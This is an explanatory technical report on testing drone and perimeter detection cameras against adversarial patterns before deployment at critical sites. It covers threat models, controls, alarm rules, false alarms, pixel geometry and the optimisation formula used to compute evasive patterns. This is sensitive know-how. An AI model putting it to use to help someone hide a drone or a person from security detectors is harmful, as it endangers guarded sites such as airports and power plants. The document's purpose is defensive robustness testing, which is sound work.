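# Testing drone detection systems against adversarial patterns before deployment at critical sites

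## How drone detection systems work and how a pattern can mislead them

A drone detection system watches the airspace around a site and warns its guards when an unauthorised drone comes near. In December 2018, drone sightings led to widespread flight cancellations at Gatwick Airport, near London. The master's thesis *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection* (Quaranta, 2025) mentions this episode and cites reports of drones close to British nuclear power plants. Most systems combine several kinds of sensor. The US Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations* lists radar, radio receivers, cameras and microphones.

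The cameras depend on a detector, a learned model that marks objects in an image and gives each a confidence score. Many sites use similar models to find people and vehicles at their fences. An adversarial pattern is a surface design computed to make a detector err. The harm it can do depends on where the detector sits in the chain of sensors and how much of the surface the camera can resolve.

### One intrusion, from first cue to operator

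If a small quadcopter takes off a kilometre from a runway, radar or a radio sensor will probably detect it before a camera does. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Attachment 3 UAS Detection Technical Considerations* lists radar and radio sensors as the most common primary sources, which raise an alert largely on their own and prompt the operator to investigate. According to the regulator, cameras and acoustic sensors typically can't do this and serve more to validate detections.

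Radar works in the dark and in all weather, but Ding, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology*, note that it has trouble distinguishing small, slow targets at low altitude. A radio sensor picks up the signals between a drone and its pilot, so it can't detect a drone that doesn't transmit. The first cue from either sensor is usually the rough position of a suspected drone, which could be a bird.

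The system then turns a zoom camera towards that position, and the detector searches each frame for a drone. A tracker links the results across frames into a track with a position, speed and heading, and predicts where the object will be next. That prediction lets the system bridge short gaps, such as when the drone passes behind a mast, so a miss in a single frame seldom matters. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step, fusion, in which software combines camera, infrared, sound and radio data to tell drones from birds. If the evidence still indicates a drone, the system raises an alarm and a person looks at the picture. In guidance summarised by Resilience Media (2026), the US government asks operators of critical infrastructure to feed such alerts into their existing incident procedures.

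The same pattern may pose quite different risks to two sites with the same detector, depending on how each site connects its radar, camera and alarm. If the radar can raise the alarm alone, the operator still gets a warning when the detector misses a drone, and can check the zoomed camera image. A pattern computed to fool a neural network has no particular effect on human vision. If the system raises an alarm only after the camera confirms a drone, the same miss can prevent the alarm altogether.

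### What the detector puts out

Much drone research uses a family of detectors called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). As Quaranta explains, a YOLO network divides the image into a grid and, for each cell, proposes a fixed number of rectangular boxes around objects centred there. Each box comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1 and probabilities for the possible classes (drone, bird, aeroplane).

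This raw list is far too long to use. Most boxes have tiny scores, and several may surround the same drone. The installer sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the software drops every box that scores below it. The software then removes duplicates through non-maximum suppression: it keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it too much, and repeats with the best box remaining. (Some newer designs train the network to give one box per object and skip this step.) The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, two boxes of 64 by 64 pixels, one shifted 16 pixels sideways, share 3,072 pixels and cover 5,120, so their intersection over union is 0.6.

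Any figure for the strength of an attack applies only at a particular detection threshold. Suppose a drone scores 0.8 without a pattern and 0.45 with one. At a threshold of 0.5, the system misses the drone with the pattern. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would let the system detect it, but would probably also cause more false alarms from birds.

In Quaranta's thesis, the attack success rate varies strongly with the detection threshold. This rate is the share of cases in which the pattern makes the detector miss the drone or score it below the threshold. For one pattern, it was 66% at a threshold of 0.50, 86% at 0.70 and 100% at 0.90. However, the pattern may not have caused all of the misses at 0.90. The percentages for this pattern correspond to whole numbers out of 99 at every threshold, so the count seems to include drones that would have scored below 0.90 without the pattern. Quaranta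 gives no matching curve for clean drones.

Detectors also miss many drones that nobody has tried to hide. *Securing the Skies* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists one detector design that reached an average precision (a summary score with a maximum of 1) of 0.970 on one public set of drone images and 0.498 on another, which requires telling drones from birds. A fair test of a pattern therefore counts only attackable cases, where the detector finds the object when no pattern is present.

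### How a computed pattern lowers the score

A neural network calculates its score through a long series of arithmetic steps, so calculus can show how each input pixel affects the result. Someone with access to the network's internals can work out which colour changes on a surface would lower the score for "drone", make those changes, and repeat the process over many pictures until one design works in most of them. The design is called a patch if it covers part of the object and a camouflage if it covers most of it.

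An attacker with that inside knowledge is a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker lacks it, and can either probe the detector from outside and observe its outputs, or compute a pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. This second approach relies on transfer, which is often poor. Quaranta computed one patch against YOLOv8 and measured the drop in recall, the share of drones that a detector finds. YOLOv8's recall fell by 0.67 from a starting value of 0.91. Recall fell by 0.21 for YOLOv5, which Quaranta had trained on the same drone pictures, and by 0.02 for YOLOv10. A plain white patch lowered YOLOv8's recall by only 0.07, so most of the damage to that detector came from the patch's design rather than from covering part of the drone.

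Patterns from the literature were even less effective. Quaranta pasted ten patches from three earlier papers onto drones and found small effects overall. One patch, repeated across the whole drone, raised a detector's recall by 0.04, and Quaranta suspects that its bright colour made the drone stand out against the background. These results suggest that downloaded patterns pose little threat to detectors they were not made for.

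Keeping a detector secret gives little protection. Quaranta adapted public YOLO models to detect drones, and many of the drone detectors that Dong and colleagues list are also modified versions of YOLO. An attacker who knows or guesses the starting model can obtain one similar to the real detector. This is a good reason to give testers white-box access, which brings the test closer to the worst case and avoids arguments about how much a future intruder might find out.

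### How many pixels the pattern gets

A pattern can affect the detector only through the pixels that record it, and geometry determines how many there are. At distance d, a camera with a horizontal field of view θ sees a strip 2 × d × tan(θ/2) wide. An object's width in pixels is its actual width divided by the width of that strip, multiplied by the number of pixels across the image.

At a distance of 300 m, a camera with a 30-degree field of view covers a strip 161 m wide. If the image is 1,920 pixels across, each pixel covers about 8 cm, and a drone 0.35 m wide is about 4 pixels wide. With a 2-degree field of view, the strip is 10.5 m wide, each pixel covers about 5.5 mm, and the same drone is about 64 pixels wide.

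The wide camera captures the drone in four pixels, which show little more than whether it is lighter or darker than the sky, and ordinary paint can change that. The zoom camera captures it in sixty-four pixels, which can show details a few centimetres across. A surface pattern can therefore affect detection with the zoom camera but hardly matters with the wide one.

Real footage spans the same range. Ding and colleagues describe one dataset, filmed at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, in which drones measure from 6 by 3 pixels to 136 by 75. The smallest was 150 m away. The average drone filled 0.02% of the image, about the area of a square 20 pixels on a side.

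Lens angle and distance set an upper limit on the detail a detector can receive. Haze, vibration, poor focus and video compression all blur fine detail, and software may also shrink the image before the detector receives it. Quaranta trained on pictures resized to 640 by 640 pixels. If a system shrank a whole 1,920-pixel frame to that width, a drone that covered 64 pixels when zoomed in would cover only about 21. Distance has a similar effect. At 1 km, the same drone covers only about 19 pixels even with the 2-degree lens.

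A longer lens captures a drone in more pixels, which helps the defender's detector recognise it but also helps the attacker, because the detector registers the pattern more clearly. The distance at which this starts to matter varies from site to site. In *Developing operational requirements for detect track and identify technology*, the NPSA, the British authority for protective security, asks sites to identify likely launch points and flight paths before they decide where to put their sensors. Those findings also determine how far away a drone will be when a camera sees it, and therefore the pixel counts that a test should reproduce.

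### Looking up at drones, looking across or down at people and vehicles

Detecting intruders at the perimeter is a different problem from detecting drones. A person 0.5 m wide and 1.8 m tall, standing 50 m from the same 30-degree camera, covers about 36 by 129 pixels, so a pattern on a jacket shows up without zoom. A vehicle has large, fairly flat panels, whereas a quadcopter is mostly arms, rotors and gaps, and it tilts as it flies. A drone is often seen against plain sky, and an intruder on foot against tarmac, grass or buildings. A result from one situation may not hold in the other, and the published evidence is very unevenly spread between them.

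Most physical trials, in which someone puts a pattern on a real object and records it with a real sensor, involve vehicles seen from above and people seen by fixed cameras. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) showed that a patch on or near a parked aircraft could hide it from a YOLO detector in overhead images without covering the whole aircraft. Du and colleagues tested patches outdoors in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), they printed the patches, placed them on or around the target objects and filmed them under different lighting. Even in this better-studied area, most methods remain digital, according to *CBA* (2023), a paper on attacks against aerial detection.

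In an early landmark paper, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé presented a patch that hid its wearer from a person detector. Four of the ten older patches in Quaranta's thesis come from that paper. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) cites earlier trials in which patterns on clothing, vehicles or equipment significantly reduced detection, and it lists fixed sensor networks among the systems concerned. *VFACamou* (2026) covers clothing meant to hide people from drone cameras, and *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) covers printed decals seen from almost directly overhead.

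"UAV detection" can mean detecting drones or detecting objects from a drone. In *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) and *EVD4UAV* (2024), a benchmark for hiding vehicles from drones, the drone carries the camera. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) puts patches on a drone, but they affect the navigation of another drone that sees them. None of these works tests whether a camera on the ground would miss a drone with a pattern on it. A buyer who finds "adversarial attacks on UAV detection" in a supplier's evidence file should ask where the camera was and what it was pointed at.

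Quaranta's thesis, written at the missile manufacturer MBDA, is almost the only work on that question. The most closely related papers study other ways of hiding a drone. *Computational Design of a Low-Visibility UAV Using a Human-Aligned Perceptual Metric* (2026) deals with human observers, and *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) deals with radio sensors. Quaranta tested the pattern digitally, using software to paste it into existing images. The test set held 100 drone pictures, picked by hand to leave out drones too small to show an effect. The thesis covers only the zoom camera in the pixel example.

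The main results concern camouflage spread over the whole visible drone. Quaranta also tried plain white and random noise in place of the computed design, and the comparison is the most useful thing in the thesis for a tester:

| Detector | Recall with no pattern | Loss with plain white | Loss with random noise | Largest loss with a computed camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
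| YOLOv8 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| YOLOv10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

The computed designs clearly had a larger effect than the controls. But on YOLOv5, random noise alone produced more than half of the largest loss, so comparing only a patterned drone with a bare one would have credited the design with an effect that almost any repainting can produce. The exact values also warrant some caution, because the thesis prints identical figures, to six decimal places, for two patterns of different colours, which looks like a copying error.

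Quaranta also streamed a doctored video to one detector as if from a live camera, and reports that the pattern suppressed detections for a good part of it. But software had added the pattern to each frame, and Quaranta leaves printing the patterns and flying them on real drones to future work. Dong and colleagues find that existing drone datasets lack adversarial realism and contain very few scenes in which a drone tries to avoid detection, so public data will not fill the gap either. For now, a site that wants to know how well its zoom camera detects a patterned drone will probably have to commission the flights itself.

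## What a robustness test has to specify and count

Before anyone flies a patterned drone, the tester and the buyer need to agree on what the attacker may do and what counts as a miss. Depending on those two choices, an attack success rate of 30% could indicate a serious weakness or a negligible one.

### Describing the attacker

A threat model is a written description of the attacker that a test assumes. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes its attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The attacker wants an overhead detector to miss a vehicle, knows everything about that detector, and can print a pattern and lay it on or around the vehicle.

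Tests need to specify the attacker's goal more carefully than they usually do, because a detector can either miss an object or give it a harmless label. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) reports how often each failure occurred in a digital trial of shore cameras that look for hostile drone boats. Patches hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, but none of 420 attempts made the detector label it as a harmless vessel. A hidden boat leaves a radar track with no matching camera detection, and a simple cross-check can raise an alarm on that mismatch. A boat labelled "fishing" passes the check, and a drone labelled "bird" would too. A test that counts only disappearances could therefore overlook the more dangerous failure.

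The usual labels for the attacker's knowledge are imprecise. Reifschneider uses "black-box" to mean transfer from a detector of a different design, while van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), use it to mean probing the target itself. *ARMOR* (2026), which covers detecting cars from above, instead separates a "transfer" attacker, who doesn't know the defence, from a "defense-aware" one, who does. It's safer to list what the attacker has: the network's design, its learned weights, its training images, details of any defence, and the number of queries allowed.

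The specification should also limit the attacker's computing time, the number of patterns they may make and the number of rehearsals. An attacker who can buy the same camera and rehearse for a month poses a different threat from one who gets a single attempt with one printed design.

The test should also limit the pattern's area and specify where it may go. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found that earlier studies of defences had used different parameters, attacks and patch positions, which prevented fair comparison. Reifschneider's patches were squares with sides about 35%, and at most 45%, of the length of the shorter side of the box around the boat. On a square box, that is about 12% of the area, and at most 20%. Quaranta's camouflage covered the whole visible drone, so comparing the two success rates would not show which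 detector was more robust.

### Fixing the view and the detector

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* shows how much the choice of distances can affect a result. In its simulated trial, one pattern fooled a segmentation model (which labels pixels instead of drawing boxes) in 69% of attackable cases from 19 to 30 metres up, but in 4% from 50 to 63 metres. A tester who took half of the cases from each band would report about 36%, while one who took nine tenths from the higher band would report about 10%. The rate also varied with viewing angle, from 29% within 10 degrees of straight down to zero beyond 60 degrees.

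A single average over all views is of little use unless the mix of views matches the mix at the site. The specification should divide the drone's approach into bands of distance and angle, and require a minimum number of cases and a separate result for each band. For a zoom camera, the tester should also record the drone's width in pixels.

Weather and blur can hide an object even without an adversarial pattern. When Reifschneider simulated motion blur, low camera angles and other difficult views, some of them hid the boat before any patch was on it, so Reifschneider left those images out of the main miss rates. Likewise, a tester who wants to measure a pattern's effect on a drone in haze has to establish that the detector finds the bare drone in the same haze.

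The exact detector also has to stay fixed, because suppliers retrain their models and Quaranta's results showed that a patch can greatly weaken one version of YOLO but barely affect another. The test record should identify the model file, the size to which the software shrinks each image, and the detection threshold, because the result no longer describes the installed system if any of these changes.

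### Counting misses that the pattern caused

Suppose a tester stages 200 encounters, each one pass of a drone through the camera's view. The detector finds the bare drone in 180 of them, which are the attackable cases. The tester repeats the passes with an adversarial pattern, and the detector misses the drone in 54 of the 180. The tester then repeats them with a size-matched control, a plain panel of the same size in the same position, and the detector misses 36.

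The raw attack success rate is 54 out of 180, or 30%, and the control rate is 36 out of 180, or 20%. Net success is the raw rate minus the control rate, or 10 percentage points. If the detector also missed the drone with the pattern in the 20 encounters where it had missed the bare drone, counting those encounters would have raised the raw rate to 74 out of 200, or 37%.

The net figure shows how much the computed design adds, and therefore whether a defence against such designs is worth buying. The guards at the site need the raw figure, because a missed drone is equally dangerous whatever caused the miss. In this example, anyone with a sheet of plain board could cause two thirds of the misses, so the sensible first remedy would be to train the detector on more drones with panels and unusual paint.

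Controls this large are realistic. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals*, controls accounted for between half and nine tenths of the raw success rate against ordinary detectors.

A drone trial could use two controls, a plain panel and a panel showing a shuffled copy of the pattern. Shuffling keeps the same pixel values but destroys their arrangement, so the comparison separates the effect of the design from the effect of its colours or shades. Van Lier and colleagues tested a faint computed pattern that software laid over the whole image, an attack that requires access to the video feed. The pattern cut the detector's average precision by 89%, a shuffled copy by 16% and random noise by less than 1%.

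The tester should keep the results paired by encounter. A net effect of 10 points could mean that the pattern hid the drone in all 36 encounters where the plain panel did, and in 18 more. It could also mean that the pattern alone hid the drone in 42 encounters and the panel alone in 24. The second outcome would suggest that the position of the sun or the angle of the drone strongly affected the results, and would leave more doubt about the design's effect.

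A robustness test should also report the share of attackable cases alongside each success rate. In the decal study, attacks had by far the highest net success rate, 0.60, against a segmentation model that had found only 27% of the vehicles in clean images. Another segmentation model, given a particular text prompt, found none. The study correctly reports the success rate for that model and prompt as undefined, because a zero would have made a model that detected nothing look perfectly robust.

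### Why a lower score may not mean a missed intruder

Many studies report a fall in average precision instead of a miss rate. To calculate it, software lowers the detector's confidence threshold step by step and works out recall (the share of drones found) and precision (the share of boxes that are correct) at each step. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is its average over several classes. A site runs its detector at only one threshold, so a fall in average precision doesn't show how many more drones the site would miss.

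Van Lier and colleagues report all three measures for a detector of military and civilian vehicles, which makes the difference easy to see. The values are averages, and the spread around them is wide:

| Pattern laid over the image | Average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Very faint | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Somewhat stronger | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

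The very faint pattern reduced average precision by a third, but the detector found as many vehicles as before. With the stronger pattern, it still found 37% of the vehicles, which is more than a reader might expect from its average precision of 0.16.

False alarms and badly placed boxes also lower average precision. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which deals with radar images, therefore also counts missed targets and false alarms separately. Its attack made the detector miss 41% of targets and produce about one false alarm per image. At a guarded site, the false alarms might draw attention to the intruder. In a driving example from *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a patch that shrinks the box around a pedestrian lowers average precision, but the car still brakes.

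Falls in confidence can mislead in a similar way. Woo and Lee's most effective digital patch reduced the detector's score for the presence of an object by an average of 86%, but this doesn't measure how many vehicles the patch hid. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector still reports an object whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.55, but misses one whose score drops only from 0.57 to 0.46. In the successful attacks illustrated in the decal study, a detector's scores fell from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the threshold.

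For its physical tests, *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* uses a measure much closer to what site operators need to know, the share of drone signals for which no box both scores at least 0.4 and overlaps the true position by at least half. The overlap rule may be too strict if the detector steers a camera, because a badly placed box can still turn the camera the right way. Testers should define a miss by what the next stage of the system needs from the detector.

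### From a missed frame to a missed alarm

Most systems don't raise an alarm on a single frame. Suppose that the rule requires detections in at least three of five consecutive frames, and that the detector finds the drone in each frame with probability p. If the frames are independent, the probability of an alarm is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms cover exactly three, four and five detections. With p = 0.9, the alarm probability is 0.991. If a pattern lowers p to 0.7, the alarm probability falls to 0.837. The detector then misses three times as many frames, but the system fails to raise an alarm about 19 times as often (16.3% instead of 0.9%). The rule compensates well for modest losses in detection, but at p = 0.5 the alarm probability is also 0.5, so the rule no longer helps.

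Consecutive frames in real video aren't independent. At 30 frames per second, five frames span less than a fifth of a second, in which a drone barely changes its angle or its background. Van Lier and colleagues trained their detector on only every fifteenth frame of their video, because neighbouring frames added no new information. A pattern that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, so misses come in runs.

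The effect on the alarm can be large. Suppose the pattern faces away from the camera in half of the encounters, and the detector finds the drone in every frame. In the other half, the pattern faces the camera and p is 0.4. The average per-frame rate is still 0.7, but the alarm is certain in the first half and has a probability of only 0.317 in the second, so its overall probability is 0.66 instead of 0.837. A tester can't calculate that figure from the per-frame average, and needs to run the actual alarm rule on unbroken video.

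1,000 frames of one flight don't count as 1,000 separate tests. Reifschneider counted each recorded boat trip once when calculating uncertainty, even where several simulated attacks started from that recording. The decal study grouped its results by vehicle. In a drone trial, the natural unit to count is the encounter, though several passes by the same drone on the same afternoon may still be very similar.

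The system has many chances to raise the alarm during an encounter, so the timing of the alarm matters as much as the final outcome. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 600 metres in 40 seconds. If the pattern delays the alarm until the drone is 150 metres away, the system has still detected it, but the guards have 10 seconds left instead of 40. The tester should record when the detector first finds the drone, when the tracker forms a stable track, how often it loses that track, and when the alarm sounds. The main result would then be the share of encounters in which the alarm sounds before the drone crosses a stated line.

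An alarm raised before the threat appears should not count as a detection. Reifschneider joined recorded tracks of harmless boats to simulated attack runs, found that two checks on the boats' movement had flagged 14% and 27% of the combined tracks before the attack began, and counted those as false alarms. A tester should do the same if a gull sets off the system just before a test drone appears.

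### Making sure the attack was a serious one

A detector can pass a robustness test because it is robust or because the attack was poor, and testers can't tell which from the success rate alone. In the decal study, a faulty attack made one segmentation model appear immune because of its design. The attack had full inside knowledge of the model but succeeded in only 0.5% of attackable cases, against 0.3% for the control. Its own measure of progress had worsened during the computation when it should have improved. After the researchers repaired the method, the success rate rose to 5.9%, which is still low and comes from a single run.

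A test report should therefore contain evidence that the attack worked as intended. Such evidence includes the record of the attack's progress and a success against a detector already known to be vulnerable. The tester can also try the attack on an artificially easy task, such as fitting a separate pattern to each image. When the decal researchers did this for 24 images, every pattern succeeded, although a single printable design for all vehicles had fooled the same model in only 42% of those images. No intruder could use a pattern made for one frame, but an attack that fails even on this easier task is probably faulty. Results also vary between runs from different random starting points, so a tester should compute several patterns and report the most effective result as well as the average.

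If the supplier has added a defence, the test needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. A pattern computed against the detector alone shows only how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could get past many defences that had done well against ordinary patches. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the original papers discussed adaptive attacks for only five of the ten defences analysed, and Zheng's team had to design the rest. A buyer therefore can't assume that the supplier has tested its defence against an adaptive attack.

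Zheng and colleagues describe defences with complex or random components as relatively robust, partly because an attacker struggles to calculate which changes to the pattern would help. This may overstate their robustness, because a faulty attack would run into the same difficulty, and another attacker may find a way around it.

Black-box attacks that only probe the detector from outside are useful here because they need no such calculation. If one of them outperforms the white-box attack, the white-box attack was too weak, since an attacker who knows more should never do worse. In Reifschneider's trial, white-box patches hid the boat from two detectors in 18% and 23% of images, while patches computed on a related detector hid it in 18% to 29%. The trial used only 33 to 37 images per detector, so these differences could easily be chance, but in a larger trial they would be a reason to check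 the white-box attack.

Black-box tests also give a better idea of what an outsider could achieve. Reifschneider's patches hid the boat in only 5% to 8% of images when the target detector had an entirely different design from the one used to make them. An approval decision should rest on the white-box and adaptive results, because details of the detector can leak and attackers can adapt their methods. The black-box results help a site judge how urgent the problem is.

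### Missed drones and false alarms from birds

Lowering the detection threshold catches more patterned drones but also causes more false alarms, so a supplier could reduce the attack success rate without improving the detector. A comparison between two products therefore means little unless both run at the same false-alarm rate.

Under the three-in-five rule, lowering the detection threshold to catch more patterned drones can also cause many more false alarms. Suppose that 200 birds cross the camera's view in a day and that the detector takes each for a drone in 10% of frames. If the frames were independent, 0.9% of the birds would set off an alarm, or fewer than two a day. Suppose the installer then lowers the threshold, which raises detection of a patterned drone from 70% to 90% of frames but also raises false detections of birds from 10% to 30%. The system now catches 99% of the patterned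 drones instead of 84%, but the guards get about 33 false alarms a day and might soon start to ignore the alarms.

The site first decides how many false alarms its guards can handle per day. The tester then sets the threshold on ordinary footage from the site, checks it on separate footage, and keeps it fixed during the attack trials. If the tester changed the threshold after seeing the patterns, the test would overstate how well the system handles unexpected ones. A defence has to go through the same steps, since it can also affect normal detection. Several that Zheng and colleagues tested lowered average precision on clean images by around five percentage points.

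An overall false-alarm rate can hide the worst cases. Reifschneider tuned the checks on boat movement to a false-alarm rate of 5% and measured 4.9% on new traffic, but the rate was 12.3% for recreational craft and zero for fishing and sailing boats. False-alarm rates probably vary as much between types of bird. A gull hanging almost still in the wind resembles a hovering drone far more than a passing pigeon does. The season may also matter, because a threshold set in a quiet month may fail during migration. The tester should report false alarms by type of bird and by season, and include enough of the species that look most like drones.

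## Digital and simulated trials

It would take months to fly a drone past a camera at every distance and angle and in every kind of light, repeating each flight with a bare airframe, a size-matched control and several patterns. Testers therefore do much of this work on a computer. In a digital trial, software pastes the pattern into existing images. In a simulated trial, it renders the whole scene, including the drone and its pattern.

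A tester can repeat exactly the same encounter with and without the pattern on a computer, but not on an airfield. Lian and colleagues, cited in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, recommend simulation for that reason. They argue that nobody can strictly control outdoor conditions, so comparisons between physical attacks often mix different conditions. But a computer trial includes only the effects that someone has programmed or photographed.

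### A digital trial, step by step

The tester starts with images in which the detector finds the object without a pattern, preferably from the site's own camera and from every distance band in the specification. The tester has to withhold some of these images from the attacker, because a pattern may work only on the images it was computed for. The decal study computed patterns on seven vehicle models and tested them on three others.

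The software then lays the pattern on the object in the right perspective. For a flat panel, it needs only the positions of the four corners in the image to calculate how to stretch and tilt the pattern. A quadcopter has few flat panels, so the tester needs a three-dimensional model of the airframe and has to work out where arms and rotors would hide the pattern. For each pixel, the software then mixes the two pictures:

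new pixel = (1 − α) × original pixel + α × pattern pixel

Here α is the share of the pixel that the pattern covers. It is 1 inside the panel, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 at the edge. A crude cut-out can leave an artificial outline that affects the detector, especially on small objects. On a panel of 20 by 20 pixels, 76 of the 400 pixels lie on the edge.

The software alters the pattern to imitate printing and photography before mixing it into the image. The model in the decal study restricts the colours to a set of inks and then randomly varies the surface's reflectance, shine and lighting. Haze, blur and sensor noise should be added after mixing, because they affect both the object and its background. A crisp pattern pasted onto a hazy photograph will have more contrast than the haze would allow, so the trial will probably overstate the pattern's effect.

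The detector then processes the finished image as it would at the site, with the same resizing and detection threshold. Finally, the tester repeats the process with the control and compares the misses.

Comparing a patch with a control can change a trial's conclusion. In *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* (2025), which deals with vehicles seen from drones, a computed patch made the detector treat 94% of vans and 90% of buses as background. The paper describes these rates as 80.76% and 80% higher than those for a patch of random colours. The rates for the random patch were therefore about 52% and 50%, so more than half of the misses did not require a computed design.

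A control occasionally helps the detector. In the decal study, one model missed much of a truck's plain, box-shaped body, and a grey square on the roof improved its outline of the truck in 96% of cases. If a tester compared a patterned truck only with a bare one, this improvement could hide some of the pattern's harm to detection.

### Averaging over views and lighting

A pattern computed for a single photograph usually stops working when the camera moves or the sun goes in. Athalye and colleagues formalised the standard remedy, expectation over transformation. The attacker's software applies the pattern under many randomly sampled conditions and looks for the design that works best on average. In general form, it chooses the pattern p that minimises

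E[ L( D( A(x, p, t) ) ) ] + a × N(p) + b × S(p)

Here x is a clean image and t is one sampled combination of distance, angle, lighting and printing. A(x, p, t) is the image with the pattern p applied under those conditions, D is the detector, and L is high when the detector finds the object. E is the average over all sampled images and conditions. N and S are the printability and smoothness terms, and a and b are their weights.

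The averaging makes a large difference. In a rendered trial of clothing that hides people from a drone's camera, *VFACamou* reports a 93% success rate for a pattern computed with the person at several sizes, and 59% for one computed without this variation. A tester who leaves out the averaging is therefore using a weaker attack.

The average covers only the conditions the attacker sampled. *VFACamou* used camera angles between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal, so the pattern may well fail from directly overhead. For a drone seen from the ground, the samples would have to include its underside, its tilt in flight and a bright sky behind it.

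Two very different patterns can also have the same average. One pattern might lower a drone's score from 0.9 to 0.1 from the front but leave it at 0.9 from the side, while another lowers it to 0.5 from both. If L is the score, both patterns average 0.5. The first hides the drone only from the front, whether the detection threshold is 0.4 or 0.6. The second hides it from both directions at 0.6 and from neither at 0.4. The average that the attacker's software minimises therefore cannot replace separate success rates by distance and angle.

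### Colours a printer can reproduce

The printability term penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each cell of the pattern, the software measures how far its colour is from the nearest one on a list of printable colours, and adds up these distances. The smoothness term, often called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring cells, so a chessboard of single cells gets a high penalty and a pattern of two plain halves gets a low one. This term accounts for the loss of fine detail in printing and photography, which affects small, sharp contrasts most.

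Both terms are only penalties, so the software may accept some unprintable colours if they make the attack stronger. The list of printable colours may also be wrong. Many studies use a generic list, whereas the decal study involved printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The typical printed colour differed from the requested one by 14.4 on a standard scale where a difference of about 1 is barely noticeable. On average, the printed colours were 46% less vivid.

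These duller colours did not consistently weaken the attack, so a digital trial without a printing model can't be assumed to overestimate its success. The researchers computed one kind of pattern with evenly spaced digital colours and another with the measured ones, and repeated each computation from three random starting points. The measured colours clearly increased net success against three of six ordinary segmentation models, but reduced it against a model that takes text prompts and against two of four detectors.

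For all four detectors, net success stayed below three percentage points with either set of colours, so the differences hardly matter in practice. Still, a tester can't correct a digital result by subtracting a fixed allowance for printing, and has to recompute the pattern with the actual printer's colours.

### The finest detail a camera can record

Software can compute a pattern with far more detail than a camera will ever register. If a pattern has R cells across a panel s metres wide, and each image pixel covers g metres of the object, then

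pattern cells per image pixel = R × g / s.

In the decal study's example, a 2-metre panel is 256 cells across and each pixel covers 0.056 metres. Each pixel therefore spans 7.2 cells in each direction and blends about 51 cells together, which alters any detail finer than a pixel before the image reaches the detector. The camera records the whole panel in about 36 by 36 pixels. A repeating pair of light and dark stripes needs at least two pixels, so the panel can show at most about 18 such pairs.

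This band limit applies equally to drones. The table uses the 0.35-metre drone from the earlier pixel example, 300 metres away, and assumes a pattern with 256 cells across its full width:

| Camera image | Size of one pixel at the drone | Width of the drone in pixels | Pattern cells per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-degree lens, full frame of 1,920 pixels | 5.5 mm | 64 | 4 |
| 2-degree lens, frame shrunk to 640 pixels | 16 mm | 21 | 12 |
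| 30-degree lens, full frame of 1,920 pixels | 84 mm | 4 | 61 |

How software shrinks the pattern can affect the result. A real pixel collects light from its whole area, so it roughly averages the cells within it. Some image software instead uses the colour of only one cell, which makes the pasted pattern sharper than any camera could record. A tester should check this setting before trusting any digital result on a small object.

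Averaging is a simplification. *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which models satellite cameras, notes that detail beyond the sensor's sampling limit can cause aliasing, where fine stripes appear as false, coarser ones. An attacker could hardly plan for aliasing at an unknown distance, but it might change how a pattern looks from one frame to the next.

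Motion blur removes further detail. Its length in pixels is the object's speed across the view, multiplied by the exposure time and divided by the size of one pixel at the object. If the drone crosses the view at 15 metres per second and the camera stays still, an exposure of 1/1000 of a second blurs it over about 3 pixels of the 2-degree image, and an exposure of 1/250 of a second blurs it over about 11. A camera that turns with the drone can avoid most of this blur, although vibration in its mount will add some back.

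In *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection*, the success rate of an ordinary patch fell from 87.6% to 42.3% as the length of simulated blur rose from 1 to 8 pixels. The rate for a patch computed with blur among the sampled conditions fell less, from 87.9% to 61.8%. The test used 200 images in which the detector had found every vehicle, apparently before any blur was added, so the blur alone may have caused some of the remaining misses. These results all come from simulation, although the paper's title refers to physical attacks.

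### What a simulator has to model

A digital trial can only use views that somebody has already photographed. With a simulator, the tester can place the camera and the drone anywhere, but has to model everything that a photograph would have captured.

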